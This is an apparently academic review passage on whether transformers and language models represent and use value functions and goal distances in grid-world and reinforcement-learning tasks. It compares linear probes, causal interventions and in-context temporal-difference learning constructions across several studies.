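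*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies transformers that continue sequences of nested brackets, a task that requires remembering which bracket to close next. A linear probe predicted the nesting depth from the activations with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89 in four harder versions of the task, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy in any of them. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by only 1.4.

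Sharma and colleagues also removed two directions that encode the distance between brackets, again without effect. Removing two random directions lowered performance by 20 percentage points on average, so the network was sensitive to damage in general, which makes the null result more informative. But the distance probe was poor, with a correlation of 0.35 and a negative R², so there was little decodable distance information to remove.

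In a further experiment, the researchers removed eight of the distance directions from the vectors that determine attention, and the share of attention on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78. So the directions that seemed irrelevant in the activations do help compute attention. They may have seemed irrelevant because the probes were fitted to the output of the last layer, where a removal comes too late to affect that layer's attention step. In a grid-world transformer, an edit after the last layer would have the same problem.

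*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies a recurrent network on a task close to grid-world navigation. The network solves 30×30 mazes by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state, and marks the path from start to goal. Linear probes classified the network's paths as valid or invalid with up to 95.7% accuracy. Removing the probe directions had small effects, similar to those of removing random directions. Larger interventions had larger effects. Setting the high-level state to zero at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, and replacing the low-level state with that from another maze reduced it by 43 to 56 points from the fifth update onwards.

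The probe accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since about 92% of the paths were valid and always guessing "valid" would be right that often. The comparison between interventions is also uneven, because replacing a complete state changes 512 numbers per square, while a probe edit changes one direction. Rodrigues and Kang fitted probes several times for whether a square lies within five steps of the goal. In the high-level state, the directions from different fits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06, hardly more than random directions have. Several nearly unrelated directions can therefore support similar predictions, which helps explain why removing just one may do little. Their probe for the distance to the goal itself, the closest counterpart to a V* decoder, gave no usable score.

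The most positive result comes from Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of puzzles being solved. In the middle layers, linear probes perfectly predicted which digits were already present in each row, column and box. The researchers then took 300 positions in which the network was about to place a certain digit in a cell, and edited the activation along three directions so that it encoded the digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box.

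After this edit, the network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. With the edit at layer 4, the score of the original placement fell from about 17 to −8. The drop is in the predicted direction, because a digit already in the row can't be placed there again. Unlike V* on the grid, such facts directly determine which moves are allowed.

But the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit also changed 98.7% of predictions at the earliest layer tested, where the probes did not yet decode the board well. With 729 possible placements, many kinds of disturbance could change the top one. Kniazev and Fijalkow report no comparison with random directions. The new prediction was legal almost as often at the earliest layer (72%) as at layer 4 (73%). Their more selective experiment supports their interpretation better. When they switched off an attention head that reads one group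 of columns, the scores of illegal placements there rose by 1.4 on average, while those in a group that the head doesn't specialise in fell slightly. Two other heads, one for rows and one for a box, showed the same pattern.

Models use only some of the directions that probes decode, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which ones. It is not known how intervening on V* would affect Fang and Rajan's network. The Sudoku result suggests that interventions are more likely to have an effect when they target quantities that directly determine the next move, which on the grid would be the angle or the action values rather than V*.

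### When a decoder fails

The reverse inference is not safe either: as noted for the tree maze, a network may use information that a linear decoder misses.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images. They compared an image of two objects with a copy that had one removed. They took the activation at the object present in both images from the network's run on the two-object image and inserted it into the run on the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the object and its position were the same in both images. Linear probes recovered the count only poorly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but inserting the activation had no effect.

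The mismatch is clear, but it doesn't show that the middle layers contain a hidden exact count. With three or four objects, the inserted activations shifted the answer towards the larger number, but often not all the way. They may carry only a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere. Similarly, a network in the tree maze might use a distance signal that is too imprecise for a good V* decoder.

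A decoder can also fail because it has the wrong target. Kniazev and Fijalkow first tried to decode the digit in each Sudoku cell and reached only about 80% accuracy, although the network solves 97.5% of puzzles. They succeeded when they decoded information about rows, columns and boxes instead. In the maze study, linear probes underestimated the information in the low-level state. More flexible probes did better by up to 17 percentage points, with the largest gain on whether the path connects start and goal. This state clearly matters, because replacing it in the middle of the computation did more damage than replacing any other state.

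In the tree maze, the activations might encode the action distance d instead of γ^d. A linear decoder for V* would then be somewhat less accurate, because γ^d is not linear in d. But its R² would still be 0.84 at γ = 0.8 if d were perfectly encoded and all states were equally common. The reported maximum is only 0.53, so an accurate linear code for distance is also unlikely. The activations could still encode the positions of the agent and the goal separately, in which case only a nonlinear decoder could compute the distance.

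Each context token could also store the value of the state that its recorded move led to. The query token would then only have to find the tokens whose moves start in its own state and pick the move with the highest value. Fang and Rajan mention that one could decode the value of a recorded state from context tokens, but they report no score for it.

Fang and Rajan's behavioural results on the grid give a partial answer that doesn't depend on any decoder. Because of the causal mask, tokens recorded before the agent first finds the reward can't contain values that depend on the goal's location. If the network relied on values stored in the tokens for its current square, it should do badly in squares it visited only before the first reward. Fang and Rajan found that it does equally well in these squares and in those it visited only afterwards. This is evidence against the network relying only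 on stored values on the grid, whether or not they are encoded linearly. The query token could still compute action values for itself in layers 2 and 3, once it has information about the goal.

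## Probes for goal distance in language models on grid worlds

Fang and Rajan's transformer only navigates, but a general-purpose language model can also move through a grid world if its prompt contains a text drawing of the board. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on such boards and fitted probes to predict the action distance d, the number of moves to the goal, rather than γ^d. They chose d because a state closer to the goal always has a higher optimal value in their grids, whatever the discount factor γ.

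### A visible board and no query token

The boards range from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, with a wall density from 0 (fully open) to 1 (a maze without loops). Each cell is one token. The model receives the complete board, writes some reasoning and then names one of four moves. On open boards all of its moves lay on a shortest path, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% did.

This task differs from Fang and Rajan's in several ways that matter for a probe. The goal is visible, so the model doesn't have to find it in a record of exploration, and the task isn't in-context reinforcement learning. Walls can make the shortest path much longer than the straight line. The prompt has no dedicated query token for the agent's current state. The agent is one symbol in the drawing, and because of the causal mask, the activation at that symbol contains nothing about the rows below it, so it can't encode the distance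 to a goal in those rows.

Arghal and colleagues instead read activations at three formatting tokens between the prompt and the reasoning, and at three more just before the answer. Activations at the first three can contain information about the whole board. But the model doesn't choose its move at those tokens, so it may not yet have computed a distance that it uses later.

### Errors of about three moves

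The linear probes and the MLPs (small neural networks) had similar scores:

| Probe | Activations | Mean absolute error (moves) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| MLP | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| MLP | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |

The MLPs have lower absolute errors than the linear probes but also lower R². After reasoning, the MLP's average absolute error is 15% lower than the linear probe's, but its squared error is 21% higher. This happens when a probe is close on most boards and far off on a few, perhaps those with long, winding paths. The MLP's extra flexibility therefore brings no clear gain in predicting distance.

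Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model develops a more accurate representation of distance by reasoning. Three of the four comparisons in the table support this, but the MLP's R² falls, and there are no confidence intervals. The reasoning may also spell out a route, in which case the activations at later tokens could encode its length from the text.

An error of three moves would be useless on Fang and Rajan's board, where always guessing three moves is off by only 1.35 moves on average. The language model's boards are larger and have walls, so a constant guess does worse there. The language model study doesn't report the error of a constant guess, but its scores suggest roughly 4.5 moves, if distances and errors are approximately normally distributed. The linear probe applied before reasoning reduces this error by about a quarter, whereas Fang and Rajan's decoder for V* reduced its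 baseline error by about three quarters on the grid at γ = 0.8.

Even this quarter may have little to do with the distance between agent and goal. Distances are longer on larger boards, and board size is easy to pick up from the text. On open boards, with all five sizes and all pairs of squares equally common, size alone accounts for 20% of the variance in distance, or 27% if the outermost cells are walls, as in the prompt's example. Squares near the edge are also farther from other squares on average. A weighted sum of board size and how central the agent and the goal each are would reach an R² of 0.35, or 0.40 with outer walls, without comparing the two positions.

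The linear probe's R² of 0.42 before reasoning is barely higher. The calculation assumes that the researchers fitted the distance probe to all board sizes together, as they did with their main map probes. It also leaves out walls, which lengthen routes and give a probe another cue. Separate scores for each board size and wall density would show how much of the accuracy remains when neither varies.

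### Path length or geometry?

Arghal and colleagues labeled each board with its true distance using A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path around the walls. But a probe fitted to path length may rely on the simpler Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between agent and goal. This equals the path length on open boards and correlates with it on others. The researchers fitted no probe to Manhattan or straight-line distance, so their study does not separate path length from these simpler distances. Testing the probe on pairs of boards with the same agent and goal squares but different walls would separate them.

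Behavioural evidence gives some reason to worry about this. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to four commercial models from 2025. Without instructions to reason, the models tended to follow the shortest straight-line distance and get lost among the walls. The study tested only behaviour and did not probe the models' internals.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) included a geometric control and tested three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on 5×5 boards with obstacles. The agent sees only the four adjacent cells, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicts the remaining path length after each of the four moves, treating unseen cells as free. With the sign reversed, these predicted lengths are action values, for which Fang and Rajan report no decoder.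 The probe ranked the best move first in at least 97.9% of states for every model, and in 99.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, although that model chose a worse move in about 38% of states.

A second linear probe predicts the distance to the goal from all 25 squares at once. Luo and colleagues scored it separately on "detour cells", where known obstacles make the path longer than the Manhattan distance. On these cells the probe was much more accurate than the Manhattan distance, and they conclude that the model doesn't merely follow a geometric shortcut.

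This is better evidence for path length than the earlier study offers, but Manhattan distance is a weak baseline. Any two routes between the same squares differ in length by an even number, so Manhattan distance is too low by at least two moves on every cell that requires a detour. A probe could beat it by adding a rough correction wherever the prompt lists obstacles, without any information about actual paths.

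On an open board, a weighted sum of the agent's and goal's coordinates is enough to pick the best move. The score for "right" is the number of columns the goal is to the right of the agent, and the score for "left" is the same number with a minus sign. "Up" and "down" are scored by rows in the same way. The move with the highest score always lies on a shortest path. Since the prompt includes the coordinates, a linear probe could find the best move from them, even though it could predict almost nothing about V* for the current square. Obstacles complicate this, but the prompt also lists which neighbouring cells are blocked. A harder baseline would be a linear probe fitted directly to the coordinates and the known cells. If a probe on the activations still did better on detours, the model must have combined this information itself.

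Luo and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention that Fang and Rajan's study lacked. Shifting the activations along the probe's directions, by the amount the readout implied, had little effect on which moves the models chose. They had more success with edits learned from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. With these edits, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 test boards instead of 14, and GPT-OSS-20B on 64 instead of 58. The second difference is small enough to be due to chance. Marking a cell as blocked may also change more in the activations than the values of moves, so the edits might work by adding information about an obstacle rather than by changing those values directly.

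### Why the linear map probe did badly

Arghal and colleagues also tried to recover the whole board from the activations. Their map probe takes an activation and one cell's x and y coordinates, and predicts whether that cell is the agent, the goal, a wall, open, or padding (which fills smaller boards up to 15×15). They apply it to every cell to build what they call a cognitive map. On 11×11 boards, an MLP probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. They infer that the model encodes the board nonlinearly.

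The inference doesn't follow, because the design puts the linear probe at a disadvantage. Its score for label c is

w_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c,

where h is the activation. All cells of a board share the same h, so the activation raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount everywhere. As a result, the cells that receive a given label always form a single convex patch, whatever the activation contains. Such a probe can't mark walls all around a board with open squares inside, let alone scattered walls. It would fail even if the activation had a separate unit for the content of every cell. An MLP can combine the activation with the coordinates, so at least part of its lead comes from the way the probe receives the cell's position.

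A linear probe with separate weights for each cell avoids the problem. Luo and colleagues used this design on GPT-OSS-20B and correctly classified 96.3% of cells as free, obstacle or unseen. They recovered the complete board in 72.2% of states. Always guessing the most common label for each cell was right for about 61% of cells and never for a complete board. The same language model can therefore represent a board in a form that a linear probe can read, at least when the board is small and the prompt lists cells by their coordinates instead of drawing them.

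The prompt's format affects how linear probes perform. Martorell's *From Text to Space* (2025) described open 5×5 boards to LLaMA-3.1-8B in six text formats and fitted linear regressions with one output for each possible agent square and goal square. The regressions performed above chance in every format, but they fit best around layer 5 for coordinates or prose and around layer 10 for drawn boards, and those fitted to one format transferred poorly to the others. They decode positions, not value or distance, although Martorell also found individual units whose activity predicts whether the model's next move is correct. A distance probe fitted to drawn boards might likewise fail on the same boards in another format.

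The MLP's maps are blurred rather than random. The MLP found 83–99% of goal cells and 72–100% of agent cells, depending on board size, but also gave neighbouring cells the same labels. The cells it rated most likely to hold the agent and the goal were on average less than two moves from the true ones, even on 15×15 boards. It located walls less accurately. An MLP could use such maps to estimate geometric distance roughly, but not to work out many detours.

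### After reasoning and after patching

Map accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while the next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to read a plan of up to ten moves from the activations all at once. It predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but only 7.3% of those predictions got all five right. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the board's layout towards representing the next action. The distance scores fit this explanation only loosely, since three of the four improved while map accuracy fell.

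They also checked the model's moves against the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on these maps, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real board were right on the decoded one. They attribute many failures to an inaccurate internal representation of the board. But usually one or two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move would be right on a decoded map a quarter to half of the time. Slightly more of the model's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real boards than on the decoded ones, so some of the errors in the decoded maps probably come from the probe.

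To test for causal effects, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 boards that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They then copied activations from the run on one board into the run on the other. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether at the tokens the probes read or at the board's tokens. Copying them at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the board's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

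The single-layer null result is stronger evidence than a null from removing one probe direction, because the researchers replaced the whole activation at the chosen tokens. A distance decoded from one of these layers before the model starts reasoning therefore has no demonstrated effect on the move. The model may still use the distance, since other tokens and layers still carried information about the original board.

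### Random walks and shortest paths

GPT-OSS-20B learned from an enormous variety of text, so it is hard to say why it encodes a board the way it does. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, controlled the training data instead. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model architecture, on a million 4×4 grids whose squares have arbitrary two-letter names. One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to produce the shortest path between two named squares after seeing a walk that visits every square once. They made a third by training the second further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as context.

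In the random-walk model, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of a square with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8. To test whether the model relied on this information, the researchers set the activations at all earlier direction words to zero, one layer at a time, while the model completed loops. For loops of four or more moves, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, so by layer 8 the model no longer needed the activations at earlier direction words.

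The shortest-path models showed no such switch. Their accuracy recovered only gradually with depth, so they kept depending on the recorded directions. Plots of their main patterns of activation also did not form a clean grid, and the model trained on complete walks represented squares in mirrored positions almost identically. But the evidence that these models have no map is less direct, because Baumgartner and colleagues report coordinate probes only for the random-walk model, and coordinates can be linearly decodable without dominating such a plot.

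A network trained on optimal behaviour can still form a map. Fang and Rajan's network also learned from optimal actions, and its activations are organised like a map of the board. But it received similar codes for neighbouring squares and had random exploration as context from the start. The third GPT-2 model was given random walks only after it had learned to use complete ones, and its square names carried no spatial information. Training a shortest-path model on random walks from the start would help to separate these explanations.

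Baumgartner and colleagues probe only for position. Their random-walk model has no goal, so it has no goal distance or value to decode. Their shortest-path models do have goals, and a distance probe at the token before the path begins would closely match Fang and Rajan's decoder, but the study doesn't include one.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) uses the term "cognitive map" in yet another sense. The study tests 11 open-weight models on family trees, orderings and similar relations. It doesn't use grids or probe for value, distance or spatial position. In a typical prompt, the model is told that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and then has to say how Alice and Carol are related. The model could compute Carol's place in the family as it reads, much as a traveller keeps track of coordinates, or it could store the two links separately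 and combine them when it reaches the question.

Qin and colleagues tested this with a second prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother instead of her daughter. They copied the activations for the second statement from that prompt into the first. If those activations had contained Carol's place relative to Alice, the answers should have followed the second prompt. The answers mostly followed the first prompt, as they would if the models stored separate links, but there were exceptions, especially in family trees.

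If a language model also stored a grid as links between neighbouring cells, its activations would not contain a cell's distance to the goal until the model had followed the links between them. A probe applied before the reasoning could then miss a distance that the model works out a few sentences later. However, combining two links is much easier than finding a route through a 15×15 maze, and a drawn board shows its cells in rows instead of listing their connections. A similar experiment on a maze could swap the activations for a single passage between two cells and test whether the decoded distances change for all the squares beyond it or only for those next to it.

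## Transformers that do estimate values in context

Fang and Rajan's argument against a value function applies to networks trained only to choose correct actions. Wang and colleagues instead trained transformers to estimate the value of a state from a record in their input. They found that the trained weights implement temporal-difference (TD) learning, a textbook algorithm, with one update per layer.

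### Temporal-difference learning

TD learning estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. It starts from a guess and corrects it after every move. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r, the algorithm makes the update

v(s) ← v(s) + α [r + γ v(s′) − v(s)].

The bracketed term is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate, v(s), and a newer one, r + γ v(s′), which takes into account what happened on this step. The Q-learning update shown earlier has the same form and step size α, but it updates action values and uses the value of the best next action in place of v(s′).

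Suppose an agent always moves right along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. C is the goal, where the agent collects a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With γ = 0.8, the true values are 0.64, 0.8 and 1. Suppose the current estimates are 0, 0.4 and 1, and α = 0.5. The agent moves from B to C. There is no reward at B, so the TD error is 0 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the estimate for B rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The estimate for A stays at 0 until the next time the agent moves from A to B.

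The estimates settle when the average TD error is zero in every state, so that v(s) equals the average of r + γ v(s′). This condition is the Bellman equation, and only the true values satisfy it.

These are the values of the policy that produced the moves, which need not be optimal. If the agent in the corridor moved left or right at random, and stayed put when it hit the wall, the values would be 0.36, 0.55 and 1. Fang and Rajan's records come from random exploration, so plain TD learning on them would yield the values of a random policy, not V*. In the corridor, those values still increase towards the goal, so an agent that compared them would go the right way.

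### One update per layer

Wang and colleagues describe each state s by a list of numerical features φ(s) and estimate its value as a weighted sum, v(s) = w · φ(s). A context token holds the features φ of the current state, the features φ′ of the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. The query token holds the features of the state whose value the network should estimate, followed by zeros. The attention is linear, so it uses the raw match scores between tokens instead of turning them into positive weights that sum to 1.

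In their construction, only the last number in each token changes from layer to layer. In a context token, this number starts as the reward. If y_i is the last number in token i, and n is the number of context tokens, each layer computes

y_i ← y_i + (1/n) Σ_j y_j (C φ_j) · (γφ′_i − φ_i),

where the sum runs over the context tokens and the matrix C sets the step size.

When all estimates are zero, the TD error of a transition is its reward, so y starts as the TD error in every context token. Each layer changes y to what the TD error would be after one more update of w using all recorded transitions at once. In the query token, the next-state features are zero, so y equals −w · φ(s), the negative of the current value estimate for the query state. The network outputs −y, and w itself never appears in the activations.

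For the corridor, give each square its own feature, and choose C so that every layer corrects the errors completely. If the query state is A, the numbers develop as follows:

| After layer | TD error, token for A | TD error, token for B | TD error, token for C | Estimate at the query token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

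Information about the reward travels back one square per layer. With separate features for each square, a three-layer network of this kind would therefore give a value of zero to every square three or more moves from the goal. On a 5×5 board, 63% of all pairs of agent and goal squares are at least that far apart. Fang and Rajan's decoding score alone doesn't rule out such a short-range computation because, as calculated earlier, a decoder that is exact only within two moves of the goal would come close to the reported error. But their network collects nearly the maximum reward, which counts against a short-range computation, because an agent four or more moves from the goal would find the same value of zero in every neighbouring square. Overlapping features could carry values further per layer, but they would also blur the differences between squares.

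A deeper network can make more updates. Wang and colleagues tested a 15-layer transformer with weights of this form on 300 randomly generated tasks with different states, transitions, rewards and policies. Its average error fell as the record grew longer, even though the weights stayed the same for all tasks.

### Does training find these weights?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on randomised versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem for value estimation. Each new chain had its own starting distribution, transition probabilities, rewards and features. The network took a stretch of experience as input and estimated the value of a query state, and the researchers adjusted its weights with the ordinary TD rule. This rule only pushes the output towards better value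 estimates, and it does not require the layers to run TD learning internally.

The three layers shared two weight matrices, and training could change every entry. On average over 30 random seeds, the matrices closely matched the construction after 4,000 chains, apart from an arbitrary scale. The entries that the construction uses had grown, while the others stayed near zero. The same architecture can also implement a related algorithm, residual gradient, but training produced TD learning. Networks with two and four layers also learned the constructed weights. A one-layer network learned a simpler variant, which works only because the estimates start at zero.

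TD learning emerged only when the tasks varied enough. It did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task, probably because the network could then store useful facts about the tasks in its weights and had less need to learn from the context. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for standard softmax attention and for tasks based on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart.

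The researchers compared the networks' weights with weights that implement a known algorithm. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a linear decoder could, because it shows what each layer computes, at least in small networks with linear attention.

Wang and colleagues partly explain why training produces weights that implement TD learning. For a one-layer network, they proved that once the weights enter a certain set, the average training update keeps them there. Some of the weights in that set implement TD learning, but the proof doesn't show that training reaches the set. In a follow-up, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, they proved that the TD weights are among the global minimisers of several pretraining losses, including a TD loss and one based on complete returns. Other weights could minimise these losses equally well, so the result helps explain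 why training finds the TD weights but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The follow-up also proved that the error approaches zero as the number of layers grows, if the input lists every state once with its exact transition probabilities. Each layer then multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.8, up to 51% of the initial error can remain after three layers, but less than 4% after 15.

### Softmax attention, actor-critic and Q-learning

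Three papers from 2026 extend the proofs to more realistic attention and to algorithms that improve a policy. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer with softmax attention. The transformer updates each state's value by a weighted average of the recorded TD errors, with larger weights for transitions that start in similar states. The paper proves that the estimates approach the true values as depth and context length grow, if more than (1 + γ)/2 (90% at γ = 0.8) of each state's attention goes to its own transitions. This condition is harder to meet when neighbouring squares have similar codes, as on Fang and Rajan's grids, though a network may learn to sharpen its attention. The paper also proves that the constructed weights minimise a pretraining loss in the limit where first the context and then the depth grows without bound.

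Liang and Lai (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that one block of linear attention can perform a SARSA or actor-critic update. SARSA estimates the values of actions under the agent's current policy. An actor-critic method keeps a policy and a value estimate and uses TD errors to improve both. The network receives the current weights of these estimates in its input and outputs the new ones. To improve a policy over many steps, another program has to act on the output, collect new experience and call the network again.

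Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, added Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy from experience produced by a worse one. Their construction uses one layer of softmax attention to compare the possible next actions and a second layer of linear attention to make the update. The first layer replaces the maximum that Q-learning normally uses with an average weighted towards higher values, and lowering the temperature τ brings this average closer to the maximum. For action values of 0.41, 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.26, like those in the earlier example, the average is 0.36 at τ = 0.2 and almost exactly the maximum at τ = 0.02.

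Experiments with trained networks support these constructions, but the training was more guided than in the original study. Xie and colleagues trained three-layer networks on value estimation but fixed some entries of the weight matrices so that the network couldn't overwrite features or rewards. As predicted, the learned weights were positive for the reward and the discounted next value, and negative for the current value. However, the published matrices are from the point in training when they most resembled the construction.

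Liang and Lai trained their networks on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions, to copy the result of a SARSA or actor-critic update. The learned weights matched the construction almost perfectly, and on 100 new tasks the networks earned about as much reward as the algorithms they copied. The actor-critic network relied on a precomputed quantity in its input. When the researchers replaced that quantity with raw features, the network no longer learned the exact policy update. Variants with single-head softmax attention also fell short. Liang and Lai's proof that training converges to the right weights covers only starting points close to those weights.

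Mo and colleagues also used imitation, training each network on 46.4 million tasks and showing it only the correct final output. The weights that compare next actions still emerged, and the network's preferred action matched Q-learning's in nearly all cases. However, the researchers specified which tokens could attend to which and listed every possible next action in the input. Their convergence proof is also local. It implies that halving the temperature τ multiplies the worst-case number of training steps by about 32 on the random tasks they analysed.

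So transformers can represent value-based algorithms, and they can learn them when the training objective requires values or the result of a value-based update. None of these experiments trained a network on optimal actions alone, so we can't infer from them what Fang and Rajan's network should have learned.

### TD errors and Q-values in a language model

Language models are trained to predict text, not to estimate values or choose optimal actions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) searched for traces of TD learning in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B. Each of its activations is a vector of 8,192 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of active features, which are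 usually easier to interpret. They trained separate autoencoders for each task and each of the model's 80 layers, then looked for the features that correlated most strongly with the TD errors and action values (Q-values) of a Q-learning agent.

In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 30 episodes, the first seven with random choices. The 70B model often learned the best policy, while the 8B model stayed near chance. Q-learning explained the larger model's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error.

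In the second task, the model read the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5×5 grid and predicted their next actions, rather than navigating the grid itself. The agents were learning to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other square. The model's predictions improved as it read more moves, and were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it used the rewards. Features in several later layers had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors. Across the layers, the best features matched the agents' Q-values more closely than they matched immediate rewards or the Q-values of an agent trained on random rewards.

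Because the goal is fixed, a feature that encodes position could produce part of this correlation, but not all of it, since the agents' Q-values also changed as they learned. The reported numbers are also the best correlations among many features, and some would be high by chance. The comparisons between Q-values and the alternatives are more reliable than the absolute correlations, because the researchers selected the best feature for each in the same way.

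In the first task, Demircan and colleagues found that switching off the TD feature in layer 34 lowered the model's rewards and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. On the grid, switching off four TD features in different layers made the model much worse at predicting the agents' moves. Switching off the features with the lowest correlation with the TD error had little effect. This is more causal evidence than Fang and Rajan have for their decoded value, but the control is weak. The low-correlation features may rarely be active, in which case removing them would do no harm, as with random directions. Equally active features unrelated to TD errors would make a better comparison.

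In a graph task without rewards, the model read a random walk of 401 steps through a network of 15 nodes, arranged in three tightly connected groups, and had to predict the next node. Demircan and colleagues tested for the successor representation, a table M(s, s′) of how often the agent can expect to visit state s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted by γ. TD learning can also build this table, using visits in place of rewards. In a world where only the goal state gives a reward, the value of s is M(s, goal) times that reward.

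The best feature had a correlation of 0.62 with the successor representation, compared with 0.49 for a table of transition probabilities. For the error signals that would train these tables, the correlations were 0.60 for the successor representation and 0.18 for the transition probabilities. Switching off the strongest TD feature, in layer 64, reduced the accuracy of next-node predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. The model therefore seems to represent which nodes lie ahead over several steps, not only the direct links.

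The results suggest that training on text can produce something like TD errors and values, but they don't reveal the algorithm the way Wang and colleagues' weight comparison does. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not trace how the model computes these features and that Q-learning matches its behaviour only imperfectly. On the grid, the features may also represent the agent in the text rather than any goal of the model's own.

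### A value probe without value labels

Fang and Rajan's decoder needs V* as its target, which the experimenter calculates from the map of the board. There is a proposal to search for an agent's value estimate without such labels. The researcher records the agent's activations h(s) during its own runs and defines a probe v(s) = w · h(s) + b. Instead of fitting v to known values, she chooses w and b to minimise the violations of the Bellman equation,

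Σ_t (v(s_t) − r_t − γ v(s_{t+1}))².

In the corridor, this requires v(A) = 0.8 v(B), v(B) = 0.8 v(C) and v(C) = 1. She can then check the probe against the rewards the agent collects on new runs, or use the decoded values to choose moves and compare those moves with the agent's.

This probe targets the value of the agent's actual policy, while Fang and Rajan's decoder targets V*, the value of the optimal policy. Suppose an agent gets stuck forever in a square two moves from the goal. At γ = 0.8, V* is 0.64 there, but the value of the agent's policy is 0. For a nearly optimal agent the two targets are almost equal, so the two methods should give similar results on Fang and Rajan's grid. They would differ more where the network makes mistakes.

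The Bellman probe also doesn't need a map, so it is useful in environments too complicated to solve exactly. But it still needs the rewards, and with true rewards, the equation's only solution for a given policy is that policy's true values. The probe is therefore fitted to find these values in the activations, whether or not the agent computes or uses them. If the agent had a mistaken estimate, for example because it expected the goal in the wrong place, the probe would not recover it, because the estimate would violate the equation.

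Leaving out the rewards would avoid this problem, but a probe that always outputs zero would then satisfy the equation perfectly. Requiring the outputs to vary rules this out but doesn't fix their scale. In the corridor, 6.4, 8 and 10 would fit as well as 0.64, 0.8 and 1. A quantity unrelated to the goal can also meet both requirements. If the activations contained a clock, the probe could turn it into a number that grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, as values do on the way to the goal at γ = 0.8. Another constraint is that the agent's policy should never be worth less than noisier versions of it, but a clock that showed the same time for both would also satisfy this.

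Agreement with the Bellman equation is therefore necessary for an accurate value estimate, but it does not prove that the agent has one. As with V*, showing that the agent uses such an estimate would require an intervention.

### What a decoder should find under each training objective

The objective determines what a network has to make available at its output, and so what a linear decoder can be expected to find there:

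| Training objective | Required output | What a linear decoder should find at the query token |
|---|---|---|
| State values | The value of the query state under the recorded policy | That value, with high accuracy in the last layer |
| The result of a value-based update | New weights w | The weights, but not necessarily the value of any one state |
| Optimal actions | A higher score for correct actions | The correct action; values only if they help to choose it or arise as a by-product |
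| Next word of a text | A probability for each word | No firm prediction |

If a network is trained to output state values, a linear probe on its last layer is guaranteed to succeed because it only has to copy the output, so we learn little from it. Probing the earlier layers and the context tokens is more informative. If the network runs TD learning as in Wang and colleagues' construction, each layer should improve the value estimate by one update, and the context tokens should contain the matching TD errors. The probe's target should be the value function of the recorded policy, which equals V* only if that policy is optimal.

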